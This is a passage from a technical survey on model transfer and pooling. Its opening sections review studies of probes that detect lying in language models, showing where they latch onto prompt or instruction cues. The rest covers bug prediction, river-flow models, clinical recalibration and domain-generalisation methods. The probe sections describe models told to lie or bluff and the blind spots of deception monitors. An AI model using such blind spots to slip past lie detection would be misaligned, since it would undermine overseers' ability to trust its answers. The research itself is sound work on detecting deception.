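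With allies, the secret number and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same, so the training data fit a truth probe and an answer probe equally well. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the expected answer add up to exactly 1. A probe with an AUC of 0.006 for truth therefore has an AUC of 0.994 for the expected answer. When Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, the AUC for truth was 1.000, so the information had been there throughout.

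The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the secret number, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. A probe trained on this game also failed on a version where the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. Its AUC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe trained on that version reached 1.000.

The same ambiguity can distort comparisons over time or between prompts. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions to a Llama model. Probes trained separately for each version had AUCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained once and left unchanged, had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies. Good performance on the diagonal therefore does not show which rule a probe has learned.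 Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe before attributing a difference to the model.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems in published probes. They asked language models factual questions in two ways, once as a normal assistant and once in the role of a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant's answers were true and the characters' were false, so the prompt alone revealed the label. To remove that clue, the researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

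They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]", although only the false answer uses the requested brackets. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the probe trained on | Prompt reveals the label | Same prompt for both answers | Truth against instruction |
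|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple statements plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes have similar scores in the first column of results and very different scores in the second. When following the instruction conflicts with telling the truth, all four tend to rank answers by whether they follow the instruction. The last probe, which the researchers developed, was trained on data that include cases where following the instruction means giving a false answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 with the same prompt for both answers is better evidence of transfer,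 because that test used characters absent from its training data.

The list of possible confusions is probably incomplete. On another language model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The results also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. Someone testing whether an answer fits the character's beliefs would judge the same probes differently.

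### Choosing the best probe for each target

Some researchers respond to uneven transfer by training several probes and using the one that suits the target. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each probe learns how a model's activations differ between a prompt to be honest and a prompt to deceive, using the same simple facts for both. They wrote versions of the prompt for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and hoaxes.

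The standard prompt gave an average AUC of 0.689 over the ten datasets. The best single probe, chosen using 50 held-out examples from each of three of the ten, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

The last figure is an upper bound on what choosing a probe this way could achieve. The researchers picked the best probe for each target after seeing the results on the same data, so part of its lead is luck. With 16 equally good probes and independent measurement errors of 0.03, the best would appear about 0.05 better than it is. The choice also requires labelled examples from the target, which a user facing a new kind of deception does not have.

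To test how much of the advantage was real, Natarajan and colleagues chose the winner on one half of each dataset and checked it on the other half. The winner came first again in 45% of splits, against 6% expected by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. The probes clearly differ, but in more than half of the splits a different probe did best on the second half. Averaging the AUC that each winner achieved on the half not used to choose it would give a fairer estimate.

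The researchers also generated data for each of the 16 kinds of deception, to test whether a user who knew the kind in advance could pick a good probe. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of the 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight.

All of these probes perform far worse than probes trained on the target dataset itself, which had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although such probes can also exploit quirks of that dataset. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match probes to the deception that worries them and stop looking for a universal detector. That is reasonable advice for probes trained on paired instructions, but these results don't cover probes trained on many deception datasets together, with which Ying and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success.

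### When every cell is perfect

Transfer scores can also be suspiciously high. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to detect lies about geography, science and history in a small language model. All nine scores in the matrix were 1.000, so a probe trained on lies about capital cities separated lies about chemistry or history from honest answers without error.

Each subject had only 12 facts. Every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detects only the fiction game would therefore get a perfect score in all nine cells without detecting lying. Nyoma also warns about this. The three groups differed in subject matter but shared the feature most likely to be a shortcut, so neither the matrix nor a held-out-group evaluation could expose it.

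In a further test, Nyoma trained probes on one kind of prompt and tested them on another, in which the model has to bluff to win a game. The average AUC was 0.873 within one family of language models and 0.821 when the family also changed. Nyoma also described the activations differently in this test, so the drop from 1.000 is not due only to the change of prompt. The result suggests that the probes detect something beyond the template, but the prompt tells the model to deceive in both formats.

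To catch such cases, researchers can fill a second matrix with the results of a model that sees only the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for published truth probes by training a classifier on counts of short strings of letters and words. In two datasets of statements comparing numbers, the text-only classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time, so high accuracy from a probe trained and tested on those datasets is little evidence that the language model represents truth. When trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text-only classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The published probes reached 97% on the same test, and the wording of the training statements cannot explain that transfer.

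A text-only classifier would presumably also score 1.000 throughout Nyoma's matrix, because the fiction-game prompt is visible in the text. But its letter and word counts cannot represent the probability the language model assigned to an answer, or whether the answer followed the instruction, so a probe could rely on either and still beat the text-only baseline.

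## Comparing one shared model with separate and partly shared models

A transfer matrix shows which groups share a rule, but the company with forty software projects still has to choose which kind of model to use. It can train one model on data pooled from all the projects, train a separate model for each project, or share part of a model across projects and fit the rest to each project's data. A model matched to one group, like the probes matched to one kind of deception, is worth using only if that group has enough labelled data and differs enough from the others.

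### A fair comparison

For each project, the company sets aside some test examples. It trains the separate model on the project's remaining examples, and the pooled model on those same examples plus data from the other 39 projects. It then scores both models on the test examples and subtracts one score from the other. This gives one *paired difference* per project, and the company uses all forty to compare the two approaches.

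Pairing matters because some projects are hard for every model. Suppose the AUCs of each kind of model vary between projects with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the two AUCs for the same project have a correlation of 0.9. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.08² × 0.1) = 0.036, and their average over forty projects has a standard error of 0.006. If the company ignored the pairing and compared the two sets of forty AUCs as independent samples, the standard error would be 0.018. An advantage of 0.02 would be about 3.5 standard errors in the paired analysis but only 1.1 in the unpaired one, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

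Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*, show how comparing models on different test examples can mislead. Their networks estimate the forces between a person's feet and the floor from the positions of body markers, so that clinics and workplaces could do without expensive force plates. One laboratory recorded six people walking, running and jumping. The other recorded ten people lifting and moving patients. For this comparison, the researchers tested each network only on people absent from its training data. When they trained on data from both laboratories, they held out one person from each laboratory in each of six rounds, so they tested on only six of the ten patient handlers. The table gives R² for the patient handlers.

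| Network | Trained on one laboratory, tested on all ten people | Trained on both, tested on six people | Apparent gain | Paired difference on the same six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional with Transformer | 0.648 | 0.715 | +0.067 | −0.004 |
| Convolutional with LSTM | 0.622 | 0.718 | +0.096 | −0.010 |
| Convolutional | 0.583 | 0.675 | +0.092 | +0.028 |

Pooling changed almost nothing on matched people. The apparent gains are large because the six people were easier than the average of the ten. Pooling also made almost no difference for the people who walked and ran, with paired differences between −0.008 and +0.001.

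A sample of six people is too small to show that pooling has no effect. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which with six pairs can reach p < 0.05 only if all six differences have the same sign. The published scores are also not quite consistent. All six walkers were test cases in both designs, yet the paired differences imply single-laboratory scores of 0.792 and 0.842 for two of the networks, while the main results give 0.727 and 0.804. The two sets of scores presumably come from different settings, so part of the apparent gain in the table may come from that difference.

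A comparison is also unfair if one model's settings are tuned more than the other's. If a team tries 60 configurations for the pooled model and uses the defaults for the separate ones, the pooled model has an advantage unrelated to pooling. Santos and colleagues gave each network 60 trials on each dataset. They also found that when they judged the trials on a random split of recordings, the search selected networks several times larger, because these could memorise the people, and the gap between results on the random split and on held-out people roughly doubled.

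Comparing the models with a simple baseline shows whether any of them is useful. For a numerical outcome, the baseline can be the group's own average, which has an R² of zero when R² is calculated within the group. Santos and colleagues added a linear model that uses one moment of the movement at a time. Its R² was 0.59 on walking and running and 0.28 on patient handling, so the networks' extra complexity improved predictions far more on the second task. For bug prediction, the baseline can be even simpler, such as treating everything as defective. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, compared 26 methods that learn from other projects and found that this baseline did better on average when costs were taken into account.

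The separate model should also have only as much data as the group would really have. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026), which studies tools that find the file responsible for a reported bug, criticises earlier work for using a project with plenty of data as the baseline. It compares a model trained on another project plus about 20% of the target project's bugs with a model trained on the same 20% alone, which is the choice a young project faces.

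### When pooling beats separate averages

The simplest model estimates a single number for each group, such as the average time a project takes to fix a bug. Suppose each of k groups has n examples. Examples vary around their group's true average with variance s² (the noise), and the true averages vary between groups with variance t². Here t² describes how the outcome varies between groups, unlike the earlier tau, which described how a model's performance varies between them.

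A group's own average misses its true value only because of noise, so its expected squared error is

separate error = s²/n

The pooled average has much less noise, because it uses all nk examples, but it aims at the average of all groups when it should aim at this one:

pooled error = (1 − 1/k) t² + s²/(nk)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

separate error − pooled error = (1 − 1/k)(s²/n − t²)

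The factor (1 − 1/k) is positive whenever there are at least two groups, so the pooled average has lower expected squared error than separate averages exactly when t² is below s²/n. The number of groups affects the size of the difference but not which approach is better. With s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, pooling is better for groups with fewer than 10 examples and worse for groups with more.

A project needs few labeled changes before its own observed bug rate is a better estimate than the rate pooled across projects. If about 20% of changes are buggy, the variance of a single label is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If true rates differ between projects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between projects, t², is 0.01. The project's own rate then becomes the better estimate after 0.16 / 0.01 = 16 changes.

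It takes more data to estimate relationships than averages. Estimating the p coefficients of a linear regression from n examples adds about p × s²/n to the squared error of its predictions. A project with 20 coefficients therefore needs roughly 20 times as many examples before its own regression beats a pooled one, if relationships differ between projects as much as the averages did in the example. So many teams would do better to share the effects of the inputs across projects and give each project its own baseline, which is a single number and often what differs most.

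### Partial pooling

Nobody has to choose between the two averages. *Partial pooling* mixes them:

estimate = w × (group's own average) + (1 − w) × (average of all groups)

With many groups, the noise in the overall average is negligible, and the expected squared error of the mixture is w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t². The weight that makes this smallest is

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

A group with little data gets an estimate close to the overall average, and a group with a lot of data mostly keeps its own. With s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, the errors are:

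| Examples per group | Weight on own data | Error, separate | Error, pooled | Error, partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

If a project with 10 examples has an average of 3.0 and the average of all projects is 2.0, the project's partly pooled estimate is 2.5. Partial pooling helps most when the project's own average and the average of all projects are about equally accurate, because its error is then half that of either one. With 90 examples, it is hardly more accurate than the project's own average.

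Calculating the weight requires an estimate of t². The group averages have variance t² + s²/n, so subtracting s²/n from their observed variance estimates t². This estimate is unreliable with only a few groups, for the same reason that tau is.

Partial pooling's advantage also holds only on average over groups, and unusual groups can do worse with it than with their own models. With 10 examples and a weight of 0.5, a group whose true average lies two standard deviations from the overall mean has an expected squared error of 0.125 under partial pooling, against 0.100 for its own average. The break-even distance is about 1.7 standard deviations, so if the groups follow a normal distribution, roughly one in twelve does worse under partial pooling. A hospital that treats unusual patients might reasonably prefer its own model, even though the partly pooled one has lower error on average.

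### Bug prediction since 2009

Researchers have been trying to share models for longest in bug prediction. Zimmermann's *Cross-project defect prediction* describes a 2009 experiment on 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, the database Apache Derby and several parts of Windows. The researchers trained a model on one system and tested it on another, for all 622 valid combinations of their 28 datasets. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded, meaning that precision (the share of flagged items that are buggy), recall (the share of buggy items that the model flags) and accuracy were all above 0.75.

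A model trained on Firefox had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88 on Internet Explorer. Transfer in the other direction failed: the model trained on Internet Explorer had a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, so it flagged almost none of the buggy code. Both products are web browsers, which suggests that a shared domain is not enough for a model to transfer. The researchers ran 375 tests for characteristics of the training and test projects that might explain successful transfer, and the results were complicated. Using projects from the same domain was associated with higher accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall.

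The 3.4% result is weaker evidence against a shared model than it seems. Each model learned from only one other system, so the experiment doesn't show much about pooling data from many systems. Whether a model meets the 0.75 threshold also depends on the cut-off and the label rate, and the threshold is hard to meet even within a single project. When Zhang applied the precision and recall thresholds to 1,286 open-source projects, models trained and tested on the same project passed in 13% of cases.

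Researchers later asked whether a single model was the right aim. Menzies, Butcher and colleagues (2011) argued in *Local vs Global Models for Effort Estimation and Defect Prediction* that data on defects and effort contain many regions unlike the whole, so advice that holds for the whole is often irrelevant to a particular region. Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction* that this evidence concerns rules for reducing defects, not predictions of which code is defective.

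*Think Locally, Act Globally* (Bettenburg, Nagappan and Hassan, 2012) compared three ways of predicting bugs and development effort. It used two bug datasets, each from one project, and two effort datasets. The global model was one linear regression on the whole dataset. For the local models, an algorithm divided the training data into two to nine clusters of similar items, and each cluster got its own regression. The third method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, fits one model whose slopes can change at certain values of an input.

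| Dataset | Median error: global | Median error: local | Median error: splines | Error variance: global | Error variance: local | Error variance: splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xalan (bugs) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Lucene (bugs) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 2.2 | 218 | 2.5 |
| NasaCoc (effort) | 3.26 | 2.14 | 1.63 | 32 | 703 | 25 |

Local models were usually more accurate but occasionally made very large errors, as the variances show. Such errors are expected when a model fits many coefficients to a small cluster. On the fourth dataset, which covers development effort, the splines cut the median error from 765 to 234.

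The researchers also report that local models fit the training data far better by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. I would discount this result because AIC grows with the number of data points, and the researchers averaged it over clusters that each hold only part of the data. Splitting the data into six equal clusters would cut the average to about a sixth even if the fit did not improve, and Xalan's AIC fell by about that much, from 2,190 to 353.

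In Xalan, three code measurements were associated with more bugs in one cluster and fewer in another. Bettenburg and colleagues conclude that global trends can mislead managers. They may be right, but clusters there averaged at most about 130 files, so some of the reversals could be chance. The success of the splines doesn't show that groups need different models either, since the relationships could simply be curved.

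Clusters of files inside one project also differ from whole projects. In *Global vs. local models for cross-project defect prediction*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) tested local models on projects absent from training and found only a minor difference compared with one global model.

Zhang instead tried to make one model work by making the projects comparable. A file with 500 changed lines might be extreme in one project and ordinary in another, so he clustered projects with similar distributions of each measurement and replaced every raw value with its rank, from 1 to 10, within its cluster. He trained the universal model on 1,385 open-source projects. When he predicted each project with a model built from the others, the average AUC was 0.655, compared with 0.615 for the projects' own models. He also applied the universal model to five projects from outside the two websites that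 supplied the training data.

| Project | Share of files with defects | AUC: own model | AUC: universal | False alarms: own model | False alarms: universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | 40% | 0.804 | 0.821 | 31% | 39% |
| Eclipse | 21% | 0.764 | 0.766 | 43% | 85% |
| PDE | 14% | 0.700 | 0.704 | 42% | 81% |
| Mylyn | 13% | 0.677 | 0.664 | 21% | 58% |
| Lucene | 9% | 0.727 | 0.750 | 22% | 64% |

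The universal model ranked files as well as each project's own model did, but it flagged far too many clean files in every project except Equinox. The typical training project had defects in 40% of its files, which matches Equinox but none of the others, so the cut-off for flagging files didn't carry over to them. A project could easily fix that by reviewing only the riskiest 10% or 20% of files.

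Differences in cut-offs may also explain part of the disagreement between studies. Hosseini and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, some of which favoured models trained on other projects and others a project's own model. In their meta-analysis, learning from other projects tended to raise recall and lower precision, and flagging more files would have the same effect.

Majumder, Xia and colleagues (2022) make the boldest recent claim of generality in *Methods for Stabilizing Models across Large Samples of Projects*. They clustered 756 Java projects by their typical measurements and tested how well the projects in each cluster predicted one another. They then compared the best predictors from the different clusters and chose a single project, whose model they used for all the rest. They repeated this ten times, each time holding out a random tenth of the projects, and reported medians over the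 held-out projects.

| Training data | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the project's own data | 94% | 5% | 91% |
| The champion project | 84% | 4% | 90% |
| All the training projects pooled | 87% | 20% | 69% |

The champion beat the pooled model on precision and false alarms, so more data from more projects did not help by itself. One possible reason is that pooling raw measurements mixes incompatible scales, the problem Zhang's ranks address. The researchers call the champion's performance similar to that of a project's own model except on recall. But the medians don't show how much the champion's recall varied. The middle half of its recalls spanned 36 points, compared with 11 for the projects' own models. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, at least a quarter of the champion's results were at 64% or lower. A table of paired differences would show which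 projects do worse with the champion and by how much.

Research from 2025 and 2026 hasn't established that sharing is better. *Security Bug Report Prediction Within and Across Projects* (2025) found that a model trained on the project's own data did better on Chromium, which has many security reports, while a model trained on other projects did better on Camel, Ambari and Wicket, which have few. However, the winning model on these three projects was the best of several candidates, and according to the paper, nobody could have known beforehand which training dataset would suit them. In *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), which predicts how much effort teams will assign to a task, models trained on 15 projects did much worse on the sixteenth than models trained on its own data. Avelino and colleagues use a partly shared approach in which the software chooses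 which of many classifiers to use for each file. It beat earlier cross-project methods in most scenarios, but they compared it only with those methods, not with a project's own model. Their "82 projects" include 62 versions of 31 projects, so only 51 are distinct.

### River flow, where pooling wins

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the weather over its basin, the area of land that drains into it. They traditionally calibrate a model to one basin at a time. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, call this a common mistake with LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence while keeping a running memory. They argue that LSTMs do best when trained on many basins.

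*The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019) supports this with experiments that varied the length of the records and the number of basins. Longer records and more basins each improved the predictions, and adding basins still helped when the training set already had hundreds. That would be surprising if every river had its own rule, because data from other rivers would then be mostly noise.

A fair test also has to consider the middle option of a model for each region. *The data synergy effects of time-series deep learning models in hydrology* (2021) divided the United States into 18 regions and compared one national network with 18 regional ones on the same measuring stations. *Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Predictions in Unmonitored Basins* (2024) made a similar comparison for water temperature at sites that supplied no training data. The national model was best at most individual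 sites.

| Approach | Typical error in its worst region (°C) |
|---|---|
| One national model | 2.34 |
| Built up from models of single sites | 3.58 |
| A model for each cluster of similar sites | 8.70 |
| A model for each region | 9.09 |

Sites where the regional model did significantly worse than the national one lost more accuracy than the sites where it did better gained. The worst failures occurred in regions with very few sites, where a separate model had little data to learn from. The national model still wasn't best everywhere. In one cluster, its error was 2.00°C, compared with 1.82°C for the method built up from single sites.

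New basins remain much harder to predict than familiar ones. *EvoBench* (2026) grouped basins into six clusters by their characteristics and held out each cluster in turn. Its score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is R² calculated within one basin.

| Model | Familiar basins | Held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 |
| EA-LSTM | 0.633 | 0.529 |
| HBV, a traditional model | 0.482 (fitted locally) | 0.416 (regional parameters) |

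The LSTM did best on rivers it had seen, and the EA-LSTM, a variant built around fixed descriptions of each basin, did best on new ones. On unseen rivers, both roughly matched or beat the traditional model fitted to each river's own records, while two newer architectures, including a Transformer, lost about 0.25 in score and fell below the regional version of the traditional model. Good average scores also hid poor results for some kinds of river. In a larger set of 1,139 basins, the LSTM scored 0.47 where snow dominates and 0.50 in dry climates. In the dry basins, it made two opposite errors that partly cancelled in the score.

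A shared model can also be the starting point for local ones. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) trained an LSTM with 260,000 parameters on 6,375 basins, then continued training copies of it on single basins. This loosely resembles partial pooling, because each copy starts from what the basins have in common and is then adjusted to one basin's data. The paper tried 50 settings for each basin and kept the one that did best on validation data, so a comparison with the shared model needs later years that were not used in that choice.

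### Why rivers pool better than software projects

Whether a group can support its own model depends partly on how much data it has relative to the model's size. A river with nine years of daily records has more than 3,000 days of data, which is plenty for estimating an average but very little for training a network with 260,000 parameters, especially since neighbouring days are alike and floods are rare. The advice against training on one basin therefore applies to large networks, and it is reasonable to fit a traditional model with a few parameters to one river. Bug predictors usually have a few dozen inputs, so a project with thousands of labelled changes can support its own predictor, but a new project can't.

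Inputs that describe each group help a shared model by reducing the variation it can't explain. In the example with s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, a group's own average becomes more accurate than the pooled model after 10 examples. If a description of each group predicts 80% of the differences between groups, the unexplained variance falls to 0.02, and a pooled model that uses the description is more accurate up to 50 examples. For basins, the description can include climate, slope and soil. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) tests the value of such inputs by training the same network on all basins with and without them. Zhang ran a similar test for software, where adding six facts about each project, including its programming language and number of developers, raised the universal model's AUC from 0.607 to 0.641.

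Descriptions only work this way with many groups. If there are forty projects and twenty descriptions, each project has a unique combination, which the model can use to identify it. With two laboratories, any difference between them is enough to tell the model which is which.

Consistent measurement may matter most for whether a shared model works. A cubic metre of water per second is the same everywhere, but story points, which software teams use to estimate effort, depend on each team's habits. The same task could be a 3 in one project and an 8 in another, and pooling more data would not fix that.

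In the ground-force study, pooling did no harm, but the relationship between inputs and outputs was largely different in the two laboratories. When Santos and colleagues trained on one laboratory and tested on the other, every overall R² was negative, ranging from −0.35 to below −10 with inputs scaled by the training laboratory's values. They conclude that the pooled network fitted a separate relationship for each laboratory, so there is no reason to expect it to work in a third.

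Some of the differences between the two laboratories came from measurement, because they used different marker layouts, camera systems and axes. The researchers rotated each person's movements to face the same way. Forgetting to rotate the measured forces too cut the R² for forward force in the walking data from 0.675 to 0.108. A physics check exposed the error before any training, because the total force on a body should rise and fall with its acceleration. The correlation between the two was −0.11 with the wrong axes and 0.29 with the right ones.

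Transfer still failed with the correct axes, even for vertical force, which such a rotation cannot affect. The two laboratories differed in tasks, equipment and people, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. To separate the causes, one laboratory would have to record both walking and lifting with the same equipment, or several laboratories would have to record the same task.

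## Changing a pooled model that fails and testing the change

A pooled model can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one usually does nothing for another. The tests in the earlier sections help tell these failures apart. It is worth first checking the data for plain mistakes, such as an outcome coded backwards or the wrong axes in the ground-force study, because none of the remedies below would fix them.

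| What the tests found | Remedy | Data needed from the group that will use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, but risks too high or too low overall | Shift the intercept | Inputs for a sample of cases, and the overall rate of the outcome |
| Good ranking, but risks too extreme or too timid | Adjust intercept and slope | Several hundred labelled cases |
| One large group dominates training | Give small groups more weight | None |
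| The model uses a shortcut | Balance the training data or remove the feature | None, but the training sources need both labels |
| The relationship differs, and known facts about the groups explain why | Add inputs that describe the group | The description, without labels |
| The relationship differs for unknown reasons | Fit separate or partly pooled models | Enough labelled cases to fit one |

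### Recalibrating with local data

De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, used 11 studies of 10,014 people whose doctors suspected a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Their starting model has three yes/no inputs: a history of cancer, calves that differ in circumference by at least 3 cm, and recent surgery. Fitted to all the studies, it is

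log odds of a clot = −2.17 + 0.98 × cancer + 1.27 × calf difference + 0.55 × surgery

When the researchers held out the second study, the calibration intercept there was 1.06 and the slope 0.63. The model's risks were too low on average and also too spread out. A hospital like this one has two possible corrections:

corrected log odds = 1.06 + predicted log odds

corrected log odds = 0.45 + 0.63 × predicted log odds

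The value 0.45, which the paper does not give, makes the two corrections agree for a patient with average inputs, whose predicted log odds are about −1.65. The table compares the results with a regression fitted to the second study alone. The figures are approximate because the coefficients above come from all 11 studies, including the second.

| Patient | Pooled model | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | Study's own regression |
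|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 10% | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Calf difference only | 29% | 54% | 47% | 51% |
| All three | 65% | 84% | 70% | 62% |

Shifting the intercept greatly improved the first two predictions but spoiled the third, which had been nearly right. The second correction came reasonably close for all three patients. Neither correction changes how the model ranks the patients, so the AUC in this study stays at 0.63, which is poor. Recalibration suits models that rank patients well, and this one would still need better inputs.

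The intercept needs little local data. If a hospital knows what share of its patients have a clot, it can choose the shift that makes the average corrected risk equal to that share, without knowing which patients they were. If it has to estimate the shift from n labelled cases with outcome rate p, the standard error is roughly

SE ≈ 1/√(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 patients and an event rate of 20%, the standard error of the intercept is 0.25, so a true risk of 20% could be estimated as 13% to 29%. With 625 patients, the range narrows to 17% to 23%. In the 11 studies, the standard error of the slope was 1.4 to 1.9 times that of the intercept, so estimating the slope equally well takes about two to four times as many patients. A hospital with too few patients can use partial pooling.

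Researchers cannot score a correction on the same patients they used to fit it. To test how well the model works in new places with a local correction, they can include the correction step in the held-out-group evaluation. In each round, they fit the correction on, for example, 100 patients from the held-out study and score the corrected model on the rest.

### Reweighting groups and training for the worst one

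Suppose the training data contain G groups, group g has n_g of the n examples, and L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g of a model with parameters θ. (A loss is a penalty that grows as predictions get worse.) Ordinary training on pooled data, which machine-learning papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the θ that minimises

Σ (n_g / n) × L_g(θ)

A large group therefore counts for more. Replacing n_g/n with 1/G gives every group the same weight. Among 11 software projects, a project with 1% of the changes would go from 1% of the total weight to 9%. However, the fit would then depend heavily on a few examples from small projects, including any noise in them.

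*Group DRO* (short for distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in the worst group:

max over g of L_g(θ)

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a simple example in which ordinary training and group DRO choose different rules. One rule has an error of 0.3 in every group. Another has no errors in half the groups and an error of 0.5 in the other half. Ordinary training picks the second rule because it has the lower average error (0.25), while group DRO picks the first because it has the lower worst-group error (0.3).

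The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats two steps. First it multiplies each weight by exp(η × L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it adjusts the model to reduce Σ q_g L_g. In the example, suppose training starts with the second rule, equal weights and η = 1. After one update, the groups where that rule fails hold 62% of the weight. The rule's weighted error is then 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31, worse than the first rule's 0.3.

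Group DRO needs to know which group each training example came from, but it needs no data from the new group. It has three weaknesses. If one group's labels are so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.4, lowering another group's loss below 0.4 does not improve the objective. A large neural network can also memorise its training data, which brings the loss near zero in every group and leaves the group weights nothing to respond to. The method therefore depends on strong regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising). Finally, it protects only against high loss on the training groups and mixtures of them.

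*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used seven datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed to treat groups of people more equally. Well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat these methods, even on measures of the worst-off group. The comparison was not entirely like-for-like, because the paper selected the ordinary models by one criterion and the specialised ones by another.

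### Methods meant for unseen groups

Machine-learning researchers call a group a domain and the problem of predicting well in a new one *domain generalisation*. Most of their methods add a penalty to the average training loss, L̄. In the table, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the features are the numbers a network computes from an input just before it makes its prediction.

| Method | What training minimises | The bet behind it |
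|---|---|---|
| V-REx | L̄ + λ × (variance of L_g across groups) | A good model does equally well everywhere |
| CORAL | L̄ + λ × (squared differences between groups in the means and covariances of the features) | Useful features have the same distribution in every group |
| DANN | L̄ − λ × (loss of a rival classifier that guesses the group from the features) | Useful features do not reveal the group |
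| IRM | L̄ + λ × Σ (dL_g/ds)², where s multiplies the model's outputs and the derivative is at s = 1 | One final prediction rule is best in every group |

The usual practical version of IRM (invariant risk minimisation) has a penalty that is zero when stretching or shrinking the model's outputs would not improve its fit to any group. For a yes/no outcome, this means the calibration slope is 1 in every group, if the intercept is fixed at zero.

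The assumption behind each method can be wrong. In the pneumonia data, one hospital had a far higher pneumonia rate than the other. Any feature that detects pneumonia must then have a different distribution in the two hospitals, so CORAL and DANN would push the network to discard it. Fomin's prompt classifiers gained almost nothing from an adversarial classifier like DANN's.

### DomainBed and the rule for choosing settings

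In the 2010s, researchers published many such methods, each tested with different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a common test covering seven image datasets, including PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of 14 methods, including ordinary training. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all.

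The table gives average accuracy in the held-out domains under three rules for choosing among the 20 tries.

| Method | Chosen on new examples from the training domains | Chosen by holding out each training domain in turn | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
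| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

No method's improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that none beat it by more than one point, which is slightly wrong because CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the second rule. A larger network improved ordinary training by 3.7 points, more than any of the 13 alternatives did. Some of the ties are unsurprising, since many of the methods become ordinary training when the penalty is set to zero. The averages are also a poor measure of group DRO, which aims to improve performance on the worst domain.

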